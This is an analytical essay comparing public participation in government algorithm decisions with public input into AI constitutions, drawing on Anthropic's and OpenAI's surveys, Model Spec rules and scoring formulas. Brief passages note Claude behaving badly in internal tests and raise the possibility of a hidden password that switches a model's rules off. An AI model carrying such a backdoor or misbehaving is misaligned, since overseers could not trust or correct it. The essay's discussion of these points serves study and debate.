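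The researchers write that Allegheny County officials recorded concerns about data security and filtered out challenges to the tool's premise. But the county's process evaluation, one of the 22 documents, also records people's fears that the tool would preserve or worsen racial and economic disparities. Those fears come close to challenging the treatment of poverty as a sign of risk. The researchers' claim that no document identifies an affected family as a participant is better supported.

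Oakland's commission, an official body, formally recommended suspending the plate readers in 2021, and Amsterdam's Participation Council put its demand to stop in formal advice. Both cases contradict the study's broadest claim, that demands not to deploy a system are absent from every official record. Officials could read both demands and overrode them. This suggests that the main obstacle was who had the power to decide, rather than how the demands were recorded.

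Both researchers coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often they had agreed, and they acknowledge that future work should. They also argue that asking people to testify and then never responding damages those people's sense of themselves as political agents, and they cite Petty's exhaustion as evidence. Many people in her position may well feel that way, but it would take interviews to find out.

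Pandey and Saxena say their theory could be refuted by a single case in which a well-designed participatory process produced real accountability over a public AI system without outside legal authority. Pennsylvania's sentencing hearings aren't such a case, because the commission kept control and adopted the tool. But the testimony helped remove the scores from the judge's form, so input that the commission was free to reject still changed the system meaningfully.

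### The case against more participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that many uses of AI don't need separate public approval to be legitimate, and that broad participation duplicates institutions democracies already have. He adds that participation takes time and money that not everyone can spare, and that participants can overlook moral problems just as officials can. He would rather make the agencies that run these systems more democratic than add a new forum for each system.

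Oakland partly supports the point about resources. By 2021 two commissioners had privately asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest, and he thought others had "checked out a bit." The volunteers were also unusual in that most had professional experience of privacy or technology. One managed responsible innovation at Facebook, and another had been San Francisco's chief technology officer. They may have been excellent judges of a data policy, but they were unelected and could not claim to represent the residents whom the cameras recorded most often or those most afraid of crime, so the council had a better claim to speak for the city when it overruled them.

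Proposition E is harder for supporters of participation to dismiss. San Francisco held a citywide vote, the most inclusive form of binding authority available, and the majority chose less oversight of the police. People who believe the public should make these decisions have to accept that result or explain why the majority should not settle the question, perhaps because a minority is subject to most of the surveillance.

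Himmelreich's argument is weaker where existing institutions did not review the decision. Detroit's council did not approve the 2017 facial recognition contract, and Amsterdam's council learned of the fraud model's pilot the month it was due to start. In such cases, an ordinance that requires a council vote gives elected officials a power they lacked and lets voters hold them responsible for the decision.

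Cities can reduce the burden by reserving the full procedure for the decisions that need it. San Francisco's auditors pointed to San Jose, which adds public outreach, review and monitoring as the privacy risk rises and sends only high-risk uses to its council. San Francisco applies the same process to everything its ordinance covers. But someone has to classify the risk first. Ofqual's grading formula and Boston's timetable posed little threat to privacy, so a city that sorted its algorithms by privacy risk alone would have exempted both from the full procedure.

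## Public input into the objectives and constitutions of AI models

Oakland's police need a council vote before they acquire a surveillance system, but companies that build general-purpose AI models write the rules for those models themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its rules a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its rules a Model Spec. Each company uses its document to train its models and judge their behavior. Both have asked the public what such a document should contain, and have published enough about the results to compare them with the government cases.

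### How a written principle reaches a model's behavior

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further to make some kinds of answers more likely than others, and this is where a constitution comes in. In Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. The next stage has four steps:

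1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. An AI model picks one of them according to a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly."
3. The developers use many such choices to train a second model that scores answers.
4. They train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

The scoring model serves as an objective function, but it has no readable list of weights. In the older method, people make the choices in step 2. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of hired raters.

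Anthropic replaced its first constitution in January 2026 with a long document that explains the company's reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude still uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its answers during training. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the document is also part of the training data, and Claude uses it to generate more data, for example by simulating conversations where its guidelines apply. Joe Carlsmith (2026), one of the document's two lead authors, said in a talk at Yale Law School that if the company asks for an "ethical" model, the word means in practice whatever Claude takes it to mean while producing the training data. He was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

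OpenAI gives each rule in its Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override the top-level rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Lower levels are defaults, so a user who asks ChatGPT to insult him for fun overrides the default against abuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company writes the Model Spec mainly for people, so that they can tell whether a behavior is intended or a fault.

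### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had members of the public write a constitution and then trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

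Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

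The researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares to get a score. Suppose the larger group is exactly twice the size of the smaller one, and 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one support a statement. Then 77 percent of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74.

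The researchers accepted statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, just above the median score of 0.70. They chose 95 partly because their training method was more likely to work with a document of familiar length, and they acknowledge that no cutoff was uniquely correct. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

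About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasized objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. More than half of its principles described good behavior, while Anthropic's focused on behavior to avoid.

To see what difference this made, the researchers trained two models that were identical except for the constitution.

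| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade school math | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, are calculated from wins in paired comparisons. The model with Anthropic's constitution led by 22 points, which corresponds to raters judging it more harmless in about 53 of 100 comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant. The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness," but in its text a higher score is better.

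The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, with a comparatively large drop in bias on disability. The test uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer, to see whether a model relies on a stereotype instead.

On a set of opinion poll questions, the model trained on the public's principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model's, at every point from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with the public's emphasis on impartiality. People may well want that, since someone can hold strong political views and still prefer a chatbot that keeps out of politics. The public's model was more forthcoming where there was evidence. When the researchers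 asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to develop and test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The projects were experiments and gave nobody a vote on OpenAI's rules. Related research has since looked for ways to divide the work between the public and experts. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), for example, combines the public's wishes with expert knowledge to guide a model's training.

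In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August. It surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose requests for which the ideal answer was a matter of opinion. Participants did not see the Model Spec.

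To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had a model read the Model Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time, which doesn't mean that 80 percent of people approved of the rules. OpenAI points out that the rules leave room for interpretation, and that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which could have influenced its reading of the rules.

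Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff and an automated system each proposed changes to reduce the disagreement. The staff, but not the automated system, noticed for instance that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the survey, lists three outcomes.

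| Subject | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified that the model may write it on any topic or politician, provided it doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics | The old wording was unclear |
| Political content tailored to particular people, which many participants favored | Not adopted | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
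| Erotica for consenting adults, which a large share supported | Deferred | Needed more research and safeguards |

The accepted change in the table mainly clarified an existing permission, while the other two would have let the model do more. The September 2025 Model Spec included improvements based on the survey, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI had not asked the participants whether the new wording was what they meant.

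The survey supported OpenAI's existing plan to allow erotica eventually. In October 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode, but OpenAI postponed it twice and then shelved it in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachments and that some investors saw too little profit to justify the risk. The system for estimating users' ages was also wrong about 10 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that participants had ranked answers without considering children's safety, so their support didn't settle whether to launch the mode with that error rate.

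OpenAI's follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), analyzed criteria that the participants had written or rated for individual requests. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted only the economics, with no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to include Islamic context or the effects on women. The full dataset keeps all of these criteria. A shorter version, limited to four compatible criteria per request, keeps the effects on women but drops the Islamic context. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

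In a test of the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The criteria matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75 percent of comparisons, so they are a better guide to what a group prefers on average than to what any one person in it wants.

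### Where things stand in late 2026

The clearest case of public input changing a text is at OpenAI, though the company's recent updates mostly have other origins. In its release notes, OpenAI credits the survey for some of the changes in September 2025. It doesn't mention the survey in the notes on the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates, which dealt with matters such as mental health, teenagers and unsupported premises. OpenAI still says it is investing in methods like the survey, and that many changes since 2024 came from public feedback, including forms and published criticism.

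Anthropic has relied more on invited experts than on surveys. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), names five people and "several Claude models" as authors and thanks outside reviewers. The reviewers came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The company has since met scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic says it hopes the meetings "might inform" the constitution and its tests.

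In one meeting, scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. This led Anthropic to experiment with giving Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments. In several internal tests, Claude behaved badly much less often when the tool was built into its decisions, although pausing to use it may have helped as much as the reminder. These outsiders made a real contribution, but Anthropic had picked them, and they were helping it achieve aims it already had.

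In September, Microsoft released a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The draft is meant to keep people in control of highly capable AI and to guide models from 2027 onward, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft published the draft before using it in training, so outsiders have a chance to influence the rules. If Microsoft publishes the comments alongside the revised text, readers will be able to see whether the comments influenced it.

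In an experiment published in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers used a language model to help groups of people in Britain find common ground on political questions. The experiment didn't set rules for the company's Gemini model, and it is unclear whether any public consultation has shaped those rules.

### Principles or answers

The two surveys asked different kinds of questions. Huang's participants voted on general statements. Ofqual's respondents had likewise approved the general aims of a grading formula, and the country later rejected its results. Almost anyone can support a chatbot that is honest and kind, but when someone asks whether her novel is good enough to publish, the chatbot's answer depends on which of these matters more, and a list of approved principles doesn't rank the two. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

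OpenAI asked participants to rank specific answers, which is closer to showing parents a complete school timetable. A participant who ranks a blunt answer above a comforting one has made a trade-off she might never have stated as a principle. But each participant saw one conversation at a time, just as Boston's parents rated each start time without seeing how it would affect anyone else. For example, a persuasive message written for one voter looks harmless on its own, and the risk OpenAI cited appears only when someone requests a million of them.

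The companies could combine the two methods by asking people for principles, training a model on the result, and then showing the same people how it answers difficult requests, including some whose answers would surprise them. Lee and colleagues did something similar at 412 Food Rescue, where participants compared two models of their own preferences and chose between them. In the AI experiments, participants neither reviewed the trained model nor approved the final wording.

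### Who answers and whose views survive

Neither survey was designed to represent everyone a chatbot affects. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with AI, although an employer or a landlord may use a model to make decisions about them. OpenAI's English requirement excluded most people in countries where few read English.

A more basic problem is that AI models can affect people who aren't part of the conversation. One of OpenAI's test requests came from a fictional manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The manager is the user, but the women who apply for the job bear the consequences. Similarly, the screening tool in Allegheny County scores parents who never see its screen. A company that measures only user satisfaction will miss these people. However, under the criteria in OpenAI's dataset, the model should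 warn the manager about the law and challenge the stereotype, so a broad sample of people can represent the interests of those who are absent to some extent.

Any method of combining answers favors somebody, as the organ and food projects showed. The formula for the public constitution let the smaller group block statements that most participants liked, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is too simple when it objects that the constitution amounts to a kind of majority rule. But the formula gave the smaller group no way to get its own priorities adopted. A statement supported by everyone in that group and half of the larger one would score 0.50 and fail.

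A statement's score also depends on how many groups the analysts find. If 88 percent of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.77 and passes with two groups, but scores 0.68 and fails with three, even though the participants' opinions are the same.

The scoring rule for OpenAI's full dataset multiplies a criterion's average rating, from −10 to 10, by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that sixteen people rate 5 on average therefore scores 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates 10 herself. This protects unusual ideas but also gives one enthusiastic person a lot of influence.

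### Wrongful refusals and harmful answers

A chatbot can make the same two kinds of error that Philadelphia's probation department weighed against each other. It can refuse an innocent request (a false positive) or help someone do harm (a false negative). The same formula for weighing them applies, so if a harmful answer is *r* times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 1/(1 + *r*).

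ITPro gives an example from Anthropic's constitution. If someone asks which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined, Claude should assume good intent and explain, because the information keeps people safe. If someone asks for instructions to make the gas, it should be more hesitant. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who ask the first question mean harm, that 1 in 20 who ask the second do, and that the harm would be equal in both cases. Answering the first and refusing the second then implies that a harmful answer is between 19 and 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Somebody at the company has to choose within that wide range when preparing training examples.

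The public has had little say in how cautious AI models should be. In Huang's experiment, both models learned from the same feedback on helpfulness and the same harmful requests, so participants could change the principles but not the mix of data, which also affects how cautious a model becomes. OpenAI's requests touched on when and how to refuse, but participants didn't learn how many innocent people a stricter rule would turn away. A jury could consider 1,000 real requests and choose between a model that refuses 30 innocent people and helps 4 malicious ones and one that refuses 120 and helps 1. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, the companies would have good reason to keep some examples secret, and perhaps to rely on experts.

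### Saying no and being overruled

Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city to stop its fraud model, but neither survey had a way to use an answer like that. Huang's participants knew they were writing rules to train a chatbot. Someone could have written that nobody should build one, but that statement can't be turned into an instruction to choose one response over another. The moderators even removed "The AI should report illegal activity," on the grounds that the model had no means of reporting anything. A principle couldn't have given it one, but the statement was still a reasonable opinion about what the company should build, and the process had no way to pass it on. OpenAI's survey also assumed that there would be a chatbot, since it let participants rank four answers and say what was wrong with them.

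OpenAI shelved the adult mode after staff, advisers and investors objected, which shows that people with enough leverage can stop an AI product, or at least part of one. The people surveyed had no power to decide whether the mode was built.

OpenAI also decides which survey results to accept, and says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. The public therefore has the least influence over rules that no user can override, and the most over defaults such as tone, which users can often change themselves. These defaults still matter because many people never change them.

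Under the legal categories for government agencies, all of this would count as voluntary consultation. OpenAI didn't have to give reasons for the proposals it declined or publish the data, but it did both. Anthropic also invites comments on its constitution, but the general public first saw the text when it was finished, much as patients could comment on the new lung weights only after they took effect. Oakland's council also overruled its advisers, but it had to do so at a public meeting, and residents can vote the councilors out.

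### Where the comparison fails

Allegheny County's tool predicts one outcome, removal from home, so critics could ask whether that was the right thing to predict. A chatbot has no single target variable. The same model explains leases, writes software and talks to grieving people, and a rule that works well in one conversation may do harm in another. A short vote on the right objective would therefore settle very little. Asking the public about many specific conversations suits a chatbot better, although the answers are harder to turn into rules.

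The users also live all over the world. Carlsmith notes that even a full democratic decision in the United States would leave out most of the people affected. Huang and colleagues expect that other populations would write different constitutions. Amsterdam could not reasonably have let applicants choose their own fraud models, but a chatbot can behave differently for different people. OpenAI suggests that future versions could have several sets of defaults, reflecting different values. Separate defaults would help with tone or religious context, but not with the manager who wants to avoid hiring women, because his preferred settings would harm other people.

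No US statute sets the aims of these documents the way the Final Rule does for organ allocation, or requires a company to answer comments on them. Consumer law still applies to what the companies sell. But if OpenAI ignored the responses to its next survey, participants would have no claim like the one Oakland residents can bring when the city violates its surveillance ordinance.

The effect of a principle is also much harder to trace than the effect of a weight. Anyone with the lung formula can work out how many points a patient loses by being farther from the donor, but there is no such calculation for a sentence about respect. In Huang's experiment, the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain why bias about disability fell, but bias also fell in eight other categories. To isolate the effect of one principle, researchers would have to train one model with it and another without it.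 *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to examine how far a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it.

Tests have since begun to cover whole documents. *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, and OpenAI released its own set of tests in March 2026. The company says its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule or teach something that contradicts it. It can also produce the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that the model behaves differently in a new situation. An accepted proposal may therefore change the text without much effect on the chatbot's answers.

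### Why developers keep the decision

OpenAI reviewed the survey internally mainly because its staff knew about risks the participants couldn't see. This is a good reason not to adopt the results automatically, especially on mass political persuasion. But OpenAI could have described the risk to participants and asked again. It would then have known whether most of them still favored tailored political messages, and so whether it was overruling an informed opinion.

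A second reason, according to OpenAI, is that nobody can keep the full set of behaviors, the training process and the consequences in mind. It says people from research, safety, legal and other departments therefore contribute, and any employee may propose a change. More reviewers will probably catch more mistakes, but all of them work for the company whose product they are reviewing.

Carlsmith gives a more democratic argument for not relying on surveys. He thinks elected governments express the public's will better than a focus group does, because their procedures are the most tested. Like Himmelreich's case against new forums, this argument is weaker where legislatures haven't taken up the choice. Carlsmith accepts this and wants governments to do much more. He also considers it unacceptable in the long run for a very small number of people to write these documents in a hurry, as they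 do now. Until governments do more, a survey may be the only way for most people to be heard.

Competition could give the public some power, since people who dislike one company's rules can switch to another's. Carlsmith supports having a variety of constitutions, but he counts only three or four leading companies, which limits the choice. Switching also doesn't help a job applicant when the employer chose the model.

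The companies disagree about how much to rely on explicit rules, and this affects what the public can debate. Anthropic prefers to explain its reasons and trust Claude's judgment, because a model that follows rigid rules may apply them foolishly. OpenAI prefers explicit rules where they are practical. It argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide which requests to refuse, and people would have no way to debate those decisions. Anthropic's approach may produce better answers, but Carlsmith concedes that readers of Anthropic's constitution often can't predict what Claude will do. Much of the training data and some of the methods are also secret, so people couldn't tell from the text alone if a hidden password switched the rules off.

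Anthropic says it wrote the constitution primarily for Claude, and calls it the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. It also says that publishing the document lets people give useful feedback. In an article featured in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the law professor replies that if the company thinks the text is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version that suits the public's needs. A version as short and clear as Ofqual's five aims would help more people take part, provided that it included the difficult cases.

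Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. But he objects that Anthropic doesn't address who is in charge of amending it. Anthropic could fix this and stay flexible by naming the people who approve changes, publishing each important change before training a model on it, and replying to the main objections, while still making the final decision itself.
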